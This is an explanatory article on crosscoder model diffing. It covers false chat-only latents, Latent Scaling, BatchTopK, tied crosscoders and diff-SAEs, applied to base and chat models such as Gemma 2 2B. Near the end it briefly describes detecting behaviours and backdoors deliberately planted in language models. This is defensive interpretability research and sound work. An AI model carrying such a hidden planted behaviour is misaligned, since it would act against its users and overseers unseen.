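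Almost all the shared latents had closely aligned decoder vectors in the two models, but for a few thousand, the correlation between the two vectors was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that in these cases the chat model uses an old concept in a new way, but they did not investigate. Such a latent might instead stand for two different concepts that happen to occur on the same tokens, or it might have fired too rarely for training to settle its directions. A search based only on decoder lengths would miss all of these latents, which are about as numerous as the chat-only ones.

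They also compare the crosscoder with an SAE trained on the base model and run on the chat model. The SAE can show that the chat model uses an existing concept on a prompt where the base model does not, while the crosscoder describes the difference between the models using concepts that only one of them has. They expect the crosscoder to be the better choice when fine-tuning uses a larger share of the total computing power.

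All of this comes from a short research update that describes its model-diffing results as very preliminary, to be treated like results presented at a lab meeting. Claude's weights aren't public, so outside researchers can't check the study directly.

### The open replication on Gemma 2 2B

The team that studied refusals in base models soon repeated the experiment on two open models, the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and published the trained crosscoder (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024, *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*). They trained its 16,384 latents on 400 million tokens, half from the Pile and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of one million conversations between people and chatbots.

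The replication showed the same main pattern as the Claude study, with three clusters and closely aligned vectors for most shared latents. A few shared latents again had very low or negative cosine similarity. However, the two exclusive clusters differed in size, with about 225 chat-only latents and 60 base-only ones. The replication team could not tell whether this was a property of Gemma or an effect of their training setup. Minder and colleagues applied their own cut-offs to the same crosscoder and counted 265 chat-only and 98 base-only latents. They also trained a larger crosscoder, with the same kind of penalty, on the same models and layer.

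| Crosscoder | Dictionary size | Chat-only latents | Base-only latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Lindsey and colleagues | 1 million | 4,000–5,000 (0.4–0.5%) | 4,000–5,000 (0.4–0.5%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, Kissane and colleagues | 16,384 | 265 (1.6%) | 98 (0.6%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues | 73,728 | 3,176 (4.3%) | 1,437 (1.9%) |

Both Gemma crosscoders had at least twice as many chat-only latents as base-only ones, so the imbalance probably isn't an accident of one training run. But the number of chat-only latents is a poor measure of how much chat training changed a model, because it varies widely between crosscoders and can include many false positives. For the same two models at the same layer, chat-only latents made up 1.6% of one dictionary and 4.3% of the other, and many of the 3,176 in the second later turned out to be false positives.

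Some latents from the replication were easy to interpret. One chat-only latent fired at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant began to answer. A base-only latent seemed to fire as the assistant started its response. A shared latent fired at the end of acronyms in brackets and raised the score of the closing bracket in both models. These examples were also cherry-picked from the small number of latents the team inspected.

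Kissane and colleagues suggest that the base-only latent appears because chat training deletes outdated representations of conversations and replaces them. A reader of their post pointed out that the chat model might instead keep the concept active on every token. The crosscoder would then absorb the concept into the constant vector $c^C$, which carries no penalty, and the matching latent would appear only in the base model. A researcher who looked only at the latents would wrongly conclude that the chat model had lost the concept.

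In the replication, an average of 81 latents fired on each token, and together they explained about 78% of the variance in each model's activations. A difference between the models that lies in the other 22% won't appear in any latent. When the researchers put the reconstructions back into the models, the next-token loss rose by 0.49 in the base model and 0.45 in the chat model. Increases of that size lower the probability of the correct next token by 36 to 39% on (geometric) average. The researchers describe the result as recovering more than 95% of the loss, but that percentage is relative to setting the activations to zero, which raises the loss far more. Kissane and colleagues judged the crosscoder good enough for research, with plenty of room for improvement.

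### Choices that affect the result

All three crosscoders read a layer near the middle of the network, which Minder and colleagues chose because they expected the richest representations there. A crosscoder at that depth can't show changes that arise in later layers. If Gemma 2 2B's name for itself forms only near the output, as the informal layer-mixing experiment suggested, a crosscoder at layer 13 would have no latent for it.

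The training text determines which concepts the dictionary can include. Both Gemma crosscoders were trained on an even mix of general text and chats. With too few chats, concepts that appear only in conversation would be rare and might be missing from the dictionary. A weakness of the chat data, LMSYS-Chat-1M, is that other chatbots wrote the replies. The crosscoder learns how Gemma processes those replies, some of which Gemma might never have produced.

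The two teams also formatted the chats differently. Kissane and colleagues labelled the turns "User:" and "Assistant:" because the official template often broke the base model. They suspected that this would make them miss some chat-only latents that fire on template tokens. Minder and colleagues used the template, which may be one reason they found so many more chat-only latents, though their dictionary was also four and a half times as large. Kissane and colleagues also left out the special token at the start of each text, because activations there are often unusually long and they feared this would destabilise training or waste latents.

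The score compares decoder lengths, so it also depends on the length of each model's activations. Minder and colleagues found that the chat model's activations were longer than the base model's, which shifted the scores of shared latents above 0.5. If chat activations were 1.25 times as long in every direction, a latent whose decoder vectors were otherwise identical would score 0.6, and at any larger ratio it would no longer count as shared. This shift could also contribute to the surplus of chat-only latents in Gemma. Researchers can rescale each model's activations to the same average length before training, as Lindsey and colleagues did for different layers of one model. Rescaling keeps the longer activations from dominating the error, but if chat training did amplify all activations, it also removes that real change.

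Minder and colleagues gave each latent the same starting weights for both models, so every latent began with a score of 0.5 and any chat-only latents had to emerge during training. They found that the initial length of the decoder vectors was crucial for training to converge. The penalty weight, $\lambda$, also needs tuning. A higher value leaves fewer latents active on each token and puts more pressure on short decoder vectors, so it can change both the number of chat-only latents and the reconstruction quality. Minder and colleagues aimed for about 100 active latents per token.

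Dictionary size involves a similar trade-off. In a small dictionary, shared concepts take up most of the latents because representing them reduces the error in both models, and a rare concept from one model may get no latent. A larger dictionary has room for rarer concepts but takes more computing power to train, and some of its latents may never fire. The computing time is modest for a model as small as Gemma 2 2B. Minder and colleagues estimate that training a crosscoder with 73,728 latents takes about 10 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, plus about 8 hours per model on a faster H100 to collect the activations.

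## Why do crosscoders report differences that are not there?

The larger Gemma 2 2B crosscoder labelled 3,176 latents as chat-only, but most of them represent something also present in the base model's activations. The label means only that a latent's base decoder vector has little or no length. Minder and colleagues traced the false labels to the L1 penalty, which can shrink a base decoder vector to zero or split one concept into two latents.

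### Complete Shrinkage

Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction, with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.25 in the base model, and a latent fires at strength 1 whenever the concept is present. If $a$ is the concept's true strength in one model and $d$ is the length of the latent's decoder vector for that model, the latent contributes

$$(a-d)^2 + \lambda d$$

to the loss. The slope of this expression, $-2(a-d)+\lambda$, is zero at $d = a - \lambda/2$. If that value is negative, the best length is zero.

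With $\lambda = 0.6$, the chat vector has a length of 0.7. The formula gives −0.05 for the base vector, so training shortens it to zero. Keeping the base vector at its true length of 0.25 would remove an error of 0.0625 but add a penalty of 0.15. With the base vector at zero, the relative norm difference is 1, so the latent counts as chat-only. The true lengths would give 0.875, which is below the 0.9 cut-off.

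Minder and colleagues call this Complete Shrinkage. In an ordinary SAE, shrinkage makes concepts look weaker than they are, but in a crosscoder it can make a concept look absent from one of the models. In this example, the penalty takes 0.3 off both lengths, so a concept gets the chat-only label whenever its base strength is 0.44 or less, because $(0.44-0.3)/0.7 = 0.2$. Without the penalty, the cutoff would be 0.2. A smaller $\lambda$ reduces the problem but leaves more latents active on each token.

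The base model's activations still contain the weak version of the concept. No latent reconstructs it there, so it becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error, where researchers can look for it.

### Latent Decoupling

A crosscoder can also reconstruct a concept perfectly in both models and still mislabel it. Suppose a concept has the same decoder vector in both models and is active in both on 100 tokens, only in the chat model on 40, and only in the base model on 20. The most informative dictionary would have a shared latent for the 100 tokens and an exclusive latent for each of the other two groups. But the crosscoder can get the same reconstruction from two exclusive latents, one that fires whenever the chat model uses the concept and one that fires whenever the base model does.

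| Dictionary | Penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ | Number of activations |
|---|---|---|
| One shared, one chat-only and one base-only latent | 100 × 10 + 40 × 5 + 20 × 5 = 1,300 | 100 + 40 + 20 = 160 |
| One chat-only and one base-only latent | 140 × 5 + 120 × 5 = 1,300 | 140 + 120 = 260 |

The L1 penalty adds up decoder lengths, so two lengths of 5 add the same penalty whether they belong to one latent or two. The two dictionaries therefore have equal losses, but the second leaves a latent free for another concept. When latents are scarce, training can favor the second dictionary even though it is less informative. Its chat-only latent has no base decoder vector, although the base model uses the concept on 100 of the 140 tokens where the latent fires.

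This is an example of Latent Decoupling, in which a latent looks chat-only because other latents reconstruct its concept in the base model. Here a single matching latent does this, but several latents can also produce the same vector together.

Minder and colleagues looked for matching latents by comparing the chat vectors of the chat-only latents with the base vectors of the base-only ones, and found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. They then checked how often one latent in a pair was highly active while the other was nearly silent. About 60% of the pairs fired mainly in different contexts, and some almost never fired together. These pairs show a real difference between the models, because the two models represent a concept in the same way but use it on different text. The pairs that often fire together are the clearest cases of decoupling. At most 109 of the 3,176 chat-only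 latents have such a close match, so single matching latents explain only a small share of the false labels.

### Latent Scaling

Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling to detect both problems by adapting an earlier correction for shrinkage in SAEs. The test measures how much of a latent's chat decoder vector is present in each model's activations, regardless of the length the crosscoder gave the base vector.

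Let $d$ be the latent's chat decoder vector, $z_i$ its strength on token $i$, and $y_i$ the vector to be explained on that token. The test finds the multiplier $\beta$ that makes $\beta z_i d$ fit $y_i$ best, by minimising

$$\sum_i \|\beta z_i d - y_i\|^2 = \beta^2 \|d\|^2 \sum_i z_i^2 \;-\; 2\beta \sum_i z_i\,(d\cdot y_i) \;+\; \sum_i \|y_i\|^2 .$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives

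$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i z_i\,(d\cdot y_i)}{\|d\|^2 \sum_i z_i^2}.$$

Researchers compute this for two choices of $y$ in each model. To detect shrinkage, they use what remains of the activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. To detect decoupling, they use the crosscoder's full reconstruction. Dividing the base model's multiplier by the chat model's gives an error ratio and a reconstruction ratio:

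$$\nu^{\varepsilon} = \frac{\beta^{\varepsilon,B}}{\beta^{\varepsilon,C}}, \qquad \nu^{r} = \frac{\beta^{r,B}}{\beta^{r,C}}.$$

A reconstruction ratio near 0 means that the latent is nearly absent from the base model's side of the comparison, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present on both sides. (The paper's formula prints the base multiplier twice, which would make the ratio 1 for every latent.)

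In the shrinkage example, the chat vector has length 0.7. No other latent reconstructs the concept, so strengths of 0.25 and 1 remain for the base and chat models. The multipliers are $0.25/0.7 \approx 0.36$ and $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$. Dividing the first by the second cancels the shrinkage of the chat vector, so the error ratio is 0.25, the true relative strength. The reconstruction ratio does not show this relative strength. It is zero because the base reconstruction contains nothing along this direction.

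The decoupling example gives the opposite result. The base-only latent reconstructs the concept in the base model, which leaves no error to explain, so the error ratio is 0. But the base reconstruction contains the vector on 100 of the 140 tokens where the chat-only latent fires, so the reconstruction ratio is $100/140 \approx 0.71$.

| Case | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio | Chat-specific? |
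|---|---|---|---|
| Weak in base, vector erased by the penalty | 0.25 | 0 | No |
| Present in base, reconstructed by another latent | 0 | 0.71 | No |
| Absent from base | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Minder and colleagues count a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The second limit is looser because dictionary vectors are rarely perpendicular, so other latents in the base reconstruction will usually point slightly along $d$ even when the concept is absent. The researchers also computed both ratios for a sample of shared latents to see what values to expect from shared concepts.

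Latent Scaling can misclassify a concept as chat-specific when chat training only changed its direction, because it looks for the chat model's direction in the base model's activations. Suppose chat training rotated a concept by 90 degrees, and the crosscoder gave each model its own latent for it. This would not increase the L1 penalty, which depends only on the lengths of the decoder vectors. Both ratios would be zero, so the chat model's latent would be classified as chat-specific even though the base model has the same concept along another direction.

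### How common the false labels are

Minder and colleagues computed the ratios on 50 million tokens. Error ratios for the chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder reached about 0.5, and many reconstruction ratios fell in the range typical of shared latents. Most of the 3,176 latents failed the combined test.

In the crosscoder from the earlier open replication, 17.7% of the 265 chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios within the range covering the central 95% of shared latents, but only 1.1% fell within the central 50%. Its error ratios were even higher than those in the larger crosscoder. Shrinkage seems to be the more common fault here, although some latents did behave as chat-specific.

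The false chat-only latents are also harder to understand. For each latent, a language model read text that activated it and wrote an explanation. The latent's score measured how well that explanation distinguished new activating examples from other texts with similar meanings. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the highest ratios scored much lower than the rest. A researcher browsing the chat-only latents will therefore find many that seem meaningless, and could wrongly conclude that the changes from chat training are mostly uninterpretable.

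### Replacing the penalty with a fixed budget

The remedy Minder and colleagues propose is to drop the L1 penalty and limit how many latents can be active. They use BatchTopK, a rule that other researchers had introduced for ordinary SAEs in 2024. For each latent on each token in a training batch, the crosscoder computes a score,

$$v_{ij} = z_{ij}\,\big(\|d_j^B\| + \|d_j^C\|\big),$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the strength of latent $j$ on token $i$. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the $nk$ highest scores and sets all other strengths to zero. The budget applies to the whole batch, so a complicated token can use more than $k$ latents and a simple one fewer. For example, suppose a batch has two tokens, $k$ is 2, and the scores are 9, 7, 6 and 1 on the first token and 5, 2, 1 and 0 on the second. The crosscoder keeps 9, 7, 6 and 5, so three latents are active on the first token and one on the second.

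After training there is no batch to compare against, so the crosscoder uses a fixed threshold, chosen to keep an average of $k$ latents active per token. The training loss is the reconstruction errors plus a small term that can make latents useful again after they have stopped firing.

Once BatchTopK keeps a latent, lengthening its decoder vector adds no penalty. In the shrinkage example, the best lengths are then the true strengths, 0.25 and 1, and the resulting score of 0.875 keeps the latent out of the chat-only group. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because the two-latent dictionary needs 260 activations to do what the three-latent one does with 160. But the three-latent dictionary needs an extra latent, so a BatchTopK crosscoder could still merge latents incorrectly if room in the dictionary is very scarce.

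Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B with the same dictionary size and about 100 active latents per token.

| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only latents | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Variance explained on held-out text | 84.4% | 87.6% |

Most of the 134 chat-only latents passed the Latent Scaling test. Their error ratios were nearly zero, and none of their reconstruction ratios fell in the range of the shared latents. None of them had a chat vector with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to a latent with a relative norm difference below 0.6, so there were no close matches like those found in the L1 crosscoder.

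Comparing 134 BatchTopK latents with 3,176 L1 latents might favour the smaller group, because it could contain only the easiest cases. The researchers therefore also compared the L1 latents with the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that had the highest relative norm differences. At every threshold they tried, more of the BatchTopK latents than the L1 latents had both ratios below the threshold. More than 3,000 of these BatchTopK latents fall short of the chat-only cut-off, so this comparison tests how well the relative norm difference ranks latents, not the chat-only label itself.

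The relative norm difference ranks latents well in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Its absolute correlation was 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio, so latents with shorter base vectors were less present in the base model. In the L1 crosscoder, the relationship was limited, and the 100 latents with the lowest error ratios were often far down the ranking by relative norm difference. Patching tests, which measure the latents' effect on the chat model's output, also support the score for BatchTopK but not for L1.

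Minder and colleagues got the same result on Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B as on Gemma. The L1 crosscoders labelled 1,844 and 2,442 latents as chat-only, respectively, but many of these failed the test. The BatchTopK crosscoders made few such errors and yielded more chat-specific latents. The researchers had to replace some of Llama's template tokens with ordinary symbols, because the model represents those tokens very differently from the rest of its vocabulary. Even the 8-billion-parameter model is small, so there is no direct evidence about the largest chat models.

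Later work has adopted BatchTopK. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts crosscoders to narrow fine-tuning, cites both shrinkage and decoupling as reasons for using it. Chaudhari and colleagues combined it with another change to the crosscoder to compare their mixture-of-experts and standard networks, and did not find three clear clusters of decoder lengths. This is consistent with Minder and colleagues' conclusion that the L1 loss produces the neat clusters. But it isn't a clean test, because the two networks differ in architecture and neither was fine-tuned from the other.

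### What the genuine latents represent

Many of the 134 latents have clear meanings. One fires on requests for harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb, and another fires on a hostile remark about French people, but neither fires on the other's example. A third fires after the model has refused. Others fire on false claims by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, requests that leave out necessary information, and requests for a summary or a particular length of answer.

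These examples add detail to the earlier finding that one direction can control refusal. The chat model seems to use separate latents for different reasons to refuse, which could all contribute to a common signal later. But the fact that these latents pass the test doesn't mean chat training created the concepts. The base model may represent them along another direction or use them on other text.

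The input format may also account for some of the reported differences. About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mostly on template tokens, and 67% have at least a third of their activations there. On these tokens, Latent Scaling can't distinguish a concept the base model lacks from one it would use if the conversation were in a more familiar format.

### What BatchTopK leaves out

BatchTopK makes the chat-only label more reliable, but it still favours shared latents. A shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2. A chat-only latent that lowers the chat model's error by 1.0 has a smaller total benefit, even though it reduces that model's error more. The crosscoder could therefore fail to learn latents for important differences.

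To remove this bias, Minder and colleagues gave each model its own budget of $k$ latents, ranked by that model's decoder lengths alone. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number that passed the test did not increase. They also tried ranking latents by the joint length of the two decoder vectors, but this did not improve the results. The preference for shared latents seems to protect against false labels, which may be why removing it didn't help.

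The shared latents may also contain differences between the models. In the L1 crosscoder, 90% of shared latents had base and chat vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In the BatchTopK crosscoder only 61% did, which leaves roughly 24,000 shared latents whose two vectors are less similar. Some of these vectors may differ because of imperfect training, especially for latents that fire rarely. But the drop from 3,176 chat-only latents to 134 doesn't mean that 96% of the differences between the models have gone away.

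### Exclusive latents that fire too often

Exclusive latents also tend to fire often and mix several meanings, a problem that correct labels would not fix. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder on small models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones.

Researchers looked for the cause in a toy model, where they knew the true concepts. They generated artificial activations for two models by adding vectors for shared concepts and for concepts exclusive to one model, then trained crosscoders on them.

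| Shared concepts | Exclusive concepts per model | Latents available | Do exclusive latents fire more often? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 75 | 4,096 | No |
| 500 | 100 | 1,024 | Yes |

When the dictionary had about nine latents for every true concept, exclusive and shared latents fired at similar rates. With fewer than two latents per concept, exclusive latents fired more often. This fits the explanation that exclusive latents compete with shared ones for places in the dictionary. If each firing reduces the error by 3 per model and adds a penalty of 1 per decoder vector, the net benefit is 4 for a shared latent and 2 for an exclusive one. An exclusive latent therefore has to fire twice as often to provide the same total benefit.

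Real models probably have far more concepts than any crosscoder has latents, so they should resemble the crowded case. But this simple calculation predicts a twofold difference in how often latents fire, while the observed difference was about tenfold. Competition may be part of the explanation, but the toy model doesn't show that it is the whole explanation.

Misattribution may also contribute. In their L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between how often a chat-only latent fires and its error ratio, so the latents that fire most often represent concepts the base model also has. This correlation disappears under BatchTopK, but exclusive latents still tend to fire more often than shared ones, so fixing the labels doesn't fully remove the pressure on exclusive latents to cover more text.

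Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also found nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents in the two models, and many of the interpretable ones in one model fired in contexts similar to those in the other. The toy model did not reproduce this balance, because an artificial model given more exclusive concepts got more exclusive latents. Removing chat transcripts from the real training data cut the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but the two models still had nearly equal numbers.

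A different toy model came closer. Its two networks drew on the same pool of concepts but did not always use a concept at the same time. Concepts that the two networks rarely used at the same time became exclusive latents, in equal numbers on each side. This closely resembles Latent Decoupling, where a concept that both models have appears once as chat-only and once as base-only. It would explain the balance without requiring chat training to remove exactly as many concepts as it adds. The surplus of chat-only latents in both Gemma crosscoders suggests that the balance depends on the models or the training setup.

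### Setting aside latents for shared concepts

If exclusive latents become crowded because shared concepts take up most of the dictionary, one remedy is to set aside some latents for the most common shared concepts and give them a lower sparsity penalty. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared. Each has one decoder vector for both models and a sparsity penalty only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual weight. These latents can fire often and represent much of what the models have in common, which leaves the ordinary latents freer to represent narrower differences.

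The exclusive latents then fired about as often as shared ones did in the original crosscoder. In a comparison of a base model with a version trained to be helpful but not to refuse, most exclusive latents had a single recognisable meaning, usually related to tool use or chatbot behaviour. A test on a model with deliberately planted behaviour also produced mostly relevant latents. However, the two models still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, so this remedy doesn't seem to address the cause of that balance. The researchers also judged qualitatively that meanings became clearer, and they present the work as preliminary.

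### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, take the opposite approach and reserve places for the differences. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. If $S_A$, $S_B$ and $S$ are these groups, the reconstructions are

$$\hat h^A = \sum_{j \in S_A \cup S} z_j d_j^A, \qquad \hat h^B = \sum_{j \in S_B \cup S} z_j d_j^B .$$

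A latent in $S_A$, the set reserved for model A, is computed only from model A's activations and helps reconstruct only those, so its decoder vector for model B is fixed at zero. These latents have their own places in the dictionary and don't compete with shared latents for them. In the main comparisons, 5% of the 131,072 latents were reserved for each model and the other 90% were shared.

The first test of the method used artificial data with 2,048 concepts, including 51 exclusive to each of the two models. The concept vectors in one model were rotated, stretched and shifted to imitate networks with different architectures. A latent counted as recovering a concept if their vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.8. The dedicated crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary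 had fewer latents than there were true concepts, as is probably the case with real models. All three methods learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter with reserved latents.

The drawback was generally a higher rate of false positives. Some reserved latents represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that this is a good tradeoff for a safety audit, because further tests can reject a false alarm but can't recover a difference that the crosscoder missed. That is reasonable if the auditors have the resources to check thousands of candidates, but it is a poor tradeoff for anyone trying to estimate how much chat training changed.

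The researchers also tested both types of crosscoder on real models, comparing Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B and using BatchTopK for each type. Both types explained 81.7% of the variance. No list of true differences exists for these models, so the researchers scored how exclusive a latent was by trying to transfer it. They trained a direct map from one model's activations to the other's, translated the latent's vector through it, and steered each model with its own version. Claude Opus 4.1 then compared the effects and scored the latent from 1 (nearly identical effects) to 5 (completely different effects).

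Reserved latents received a score of 5 more often than the 500 latents per model that a standard crosscoder ranked as most exclusive. Many of those top-ranked latents scored 1, meaning their effects transferred almost perfectly. Scores for shared latents were nearly the same under both methods, so the difference was specific to the exclusive ones.

A high score can also result from a failed translation. One latent with the maximum score made Llama write about floating islands, but its translated version made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user", even though Qwen surely has some representation of islands. Jiralerspong and Bricken similarly distinguish a direction that only one model has from a concept that only one model represents.

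The method did find some differences that affect behaviour. Steering with one Qwen latent changed how closely Qwen's answers followed the Chinese government's positions, and a Llama latent controlled claims of American superiority. The standard crosscoder found only a version of the Qwen latent that was less exclusive to Qwen. But most reserved latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied with the random start of training. All three runs with 5% partitions found the main Qwen latent, but only two found the Llama one.

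The evidence is weaker for base and chat models. In preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", similar latents that appear on both sides, a problem Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had also seen. Reserved latents could make this worse, because two models with a common origin may have few truly exclusive concepts to fill them. Reserving 5% of the Gemma dictionary for the chat model would set aside 3,686 latents, whereas the BatchTopK crosscoder labelled only 134 as chat-only. The rest could fill with copies of shared concepts, and the decoder lengths would not reveal this, because the crosscoder fixes their base vectors at zero from the start. Researchers would still need Latent Scaling, or another test outside the dictionary, to decide which reserved latents are chat-specific.

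## What other methods compare the activations of the two models?

A latent can pass the Latent Scaling test even if the base model already has its concept. The test weights each token by how strongly the latent fires there, so tokens where the latent is inactive don't affect the result. Suppose the base model uses a refusal direction only on legal disclaimers, while the chat model also uses it in chats, and a latent fires only on the chats. Both ratios are then zero, as they would be if chat training had created the direction. Several other methods use the same activations but differ in how well they distinguish a new concept from an old one used in new places.

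### The tied crosscoder

In a standard crosscoder, the two models share each latent's strength. The tied crosscoder, which Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, credit to Aranguri (2025), removes this restriction. It arranges latents in groups of three: a shared latent, a base latent and a chat latent. Each has its own encoder, but all three use the same pair of decoder vectors:

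$$\hat h^B = \sum_i (z_i^S + z_i^B)\, d_i^B, \qquad \hat h^C = \sum_i (z_i^S + z_i^C)\, d_i^C .$$

Here $z_i^S$, $z_i^B$ and $z_i^C$ are the strengths of the shared, base and chat latents in group $i$. The shared latent can fire if both models use the concept on a token. If only the chat model uses it, the chat latent can add the same vector $d_i^C$ to only the chat reconstruction.

The sparsity penalty includes a factor $\eta$ that makes the single-model latents more expensive:

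$$\lambda \sum_i \Big[ z_i^S\big(\|d_i^B\| + \|d_i^C\|\big) + \eta\,\big(z_i^B \|d_i^B\| + z_i^C \|d_i^C\|\big)\Big].$$

With $\eta = 1$, a shared latent adds the same penalty as a base latent and a chat latent firing together, which is why Latent Decoupling can occur. Suppose again that a concept with decoder lengths of 5 is active in both models on 100 tokens, only in the chat model on 40, and only in the base model on 20. With $\eta = 2$, using the shared latent for the 100 tokens gives a penalty of $100 \times 10 + 2\,(40 \times 5 + 20 \times 5) = 1{,}600$ before multiplying by $\lambda$. Using only the base and chat latents gives $2\,(140 \times 5 + 120 \times 5) = 2{,}600$. Training therefore favours the first arrangement, which keeps the concept in one group and shows where it is active in each model.

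Its developer trained 16,384 such groups on layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B, using $\eta = 2$ and 250 million tokens of general text and chats. The developer measured how novel a group's use is in the chat model by dividing the number of tokens where the chat latent fires by the number where the shared latent fires. The example above would score 0.4. Most groups with a high score and little activity in the base latent had a clear meaning, such as detecting instructions, refusing, being willing to help or writing step-by-step lists.

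One group, with a score of about 0.2, concerns refusals. Its chat latent fires when the assistant declines a request in chat data, and its base latent fires on refusals in question-and-answer passages in general text. In a second group, the chat latent fires on similar refusals by the assistant, but the base latent fires most strongly on legal and medical disclaimers. The developer infers that chat training brings together several kinds of refusal from pretraining, which would fit the finding that base models already refuse some harmful requests.

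The grouping suggests a connection, but the penalty can also group unrelated concepts. For example, a chat concept and a different base concept, each with length 5, may often occur on the same token. One shared latent adds 10 to the penalty, while separate base and chat latents add 20. Comparing the directions of the two decoder vectors would help distinguish related concepts from accidental pairings.

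The experiment found no wholly new chat concept, because whenever a chat latent fired on some tokens, the shared latent in its group fired on even more. The same bias affects this result. The developer suspected that a smaller $\eta$ might reveal such concepts but had tried only 2. The result therefore can't show that chat training creates nothing new at this layer.

### When fine-tuning changes what goes together

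Fine-tuning might lead models to use old concepts in new places by changing which concepts are active together. The tied crosscoder's developer tested this with blue and green, two concepts that Gemma 2 2B already represents. The developer fine-tuned two copies of the model, each on 1,000 passages that continue with "blue" and 1,000 that continue with "green". One copy's passages had the correct colours, while half of the other's had the colours swapped, so that "green" followed blue contexts as often as "blue" did.

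A standard crosscoder trained on these two copies found one latent exclusive to each model, and each latent raised the scores of both colours. Their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97, so the crosscoder represented nearly the same direction twice, although neither model had gained or lost the concept of a colour. The comparison counted a latent as exclusive if its relative norm difference was below 0.3 or above 0.7, which allowed the shorter vector to be up to 60% as long as the other. Under the usual cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.9, these latents might not have counted as exclusive.

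When the developer compared the swapped copy with the original Gemma model, the fine-tuned side again had an exclusive blue-green latent. No base-only latent matched it, but a shared latent pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.91. A search only for matching exclusive latents would have missed this. The developer left as a next step testing whether a tied crosscoder would group the copies of the concept together, so there is no direct evidence that it solves the problem in this controlled case.

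A second experiment tested whether harmfulness and refusal are related differently in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, using a separate SAE for each model at layer 20. Each model had two lists of latents. The first contained latents that were more active on 84 prompts likely to continue with "I cannot" than on 84 likely to continue with "Yes". The second contained latents that were more active on 250 harmful requests than on 250 harmless ones. The Jaccard overlap between the two lists was about 0.19 in the base model and 0.39 in the chat model. If the lists were equally long, they shared about 32% of their entries in the base model and 56% in the chat model.

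The experiment's write-up is inconsistent about the direction of this result. Its summary says that harm and refusal are more correlated in the base model, but its explanation and numbers show a higher correlation in the chat model. The numbers should take precedence, and they also fit the idea that chat training links refusal more closely to harm. They are still weak evidence, because the two SAEs have different dictionaries and a latent is added to a list if its total activation is higher by any amount, so noise can affect both lists.

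Shportko and colleagues compared the Qwen 2.5 3B base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call tools. They used 48 crosscoders, some standard and some with reserved latents. Replacing the base model's activations with the crosscoders' reconstructions raised its rate of naming a correct tool from 0% to 6.8% on average, but it never produced the required format. They suggest that choosing a tool relies partly on directions the two models share, while writing the call relies on more specific ones.

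This could mean that training reused one part of the ability and added another, but there are other explanations. The reconstructions also raised the trained model's own accuracy from 19% to 50%, so they did more than reproduce its activations. And if the encoder read both models' activations, the trained model could have supplied information through the shared latents. In the crosscoders that reserved 5% of latents for each model, penalizing exclusive latents reduced the trained model's gain from 34.8 to 25.8 percentage points. Shportko and colleagues infer that the penalty pushed tool-related information into the shared latents. How exclusive an ability looks therefore depends partly on how the crosscoder is trained.

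### The diff-SAE

A diff-SAE learns its dictionary from the difference between the two activations on each token, $\delta = h^C - h^B$. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, writes its loss as

$$L = \|\delta - \hat\delta\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|, \qquad \hat\delta = W_{\text{out}}z + b .$$

This is an ordinary SAE with a different input. Two projects on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B used BatchTopK instead of a sparsity penalty.

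Subtraction removes whatever the two models represent identically. In the earlier example with a French axis and a refusal axis, the base activation was $(4,\,0.04)$ and the chat activation was $(5,\,5)$, so their difference is $(1,\,4.96)$. The four units of French that both models have cancel, leaving more of the dictionary for refusal. One unit of French remains because the chat activation is stronger along that axis. Gemma's chat activations are generally longer than its base activations, so a diff-SAE could learn latents for ordinary concepts that have only grown stronger.

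Once the shared content is removed, a small dictionary can capture much of what remains. In one of the Gemma projects, an informal follow-up to the study by Minder and colleagues, a dictionary with 2,304 latents, as many as the activation has dimensions, explained 76% of the variance, compared with 82% for a larger diff-SAE. Kumar got the same score with dictionaries of 3,840 and 30,720 latents when looking for a hidden behaviour planted in a much smaller model. Both got the highest possible score, so the test couldn't show whether the larger one was better.

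The cost of subtraction is that very different changes can look the same. Here are three possible changes along a single direction:

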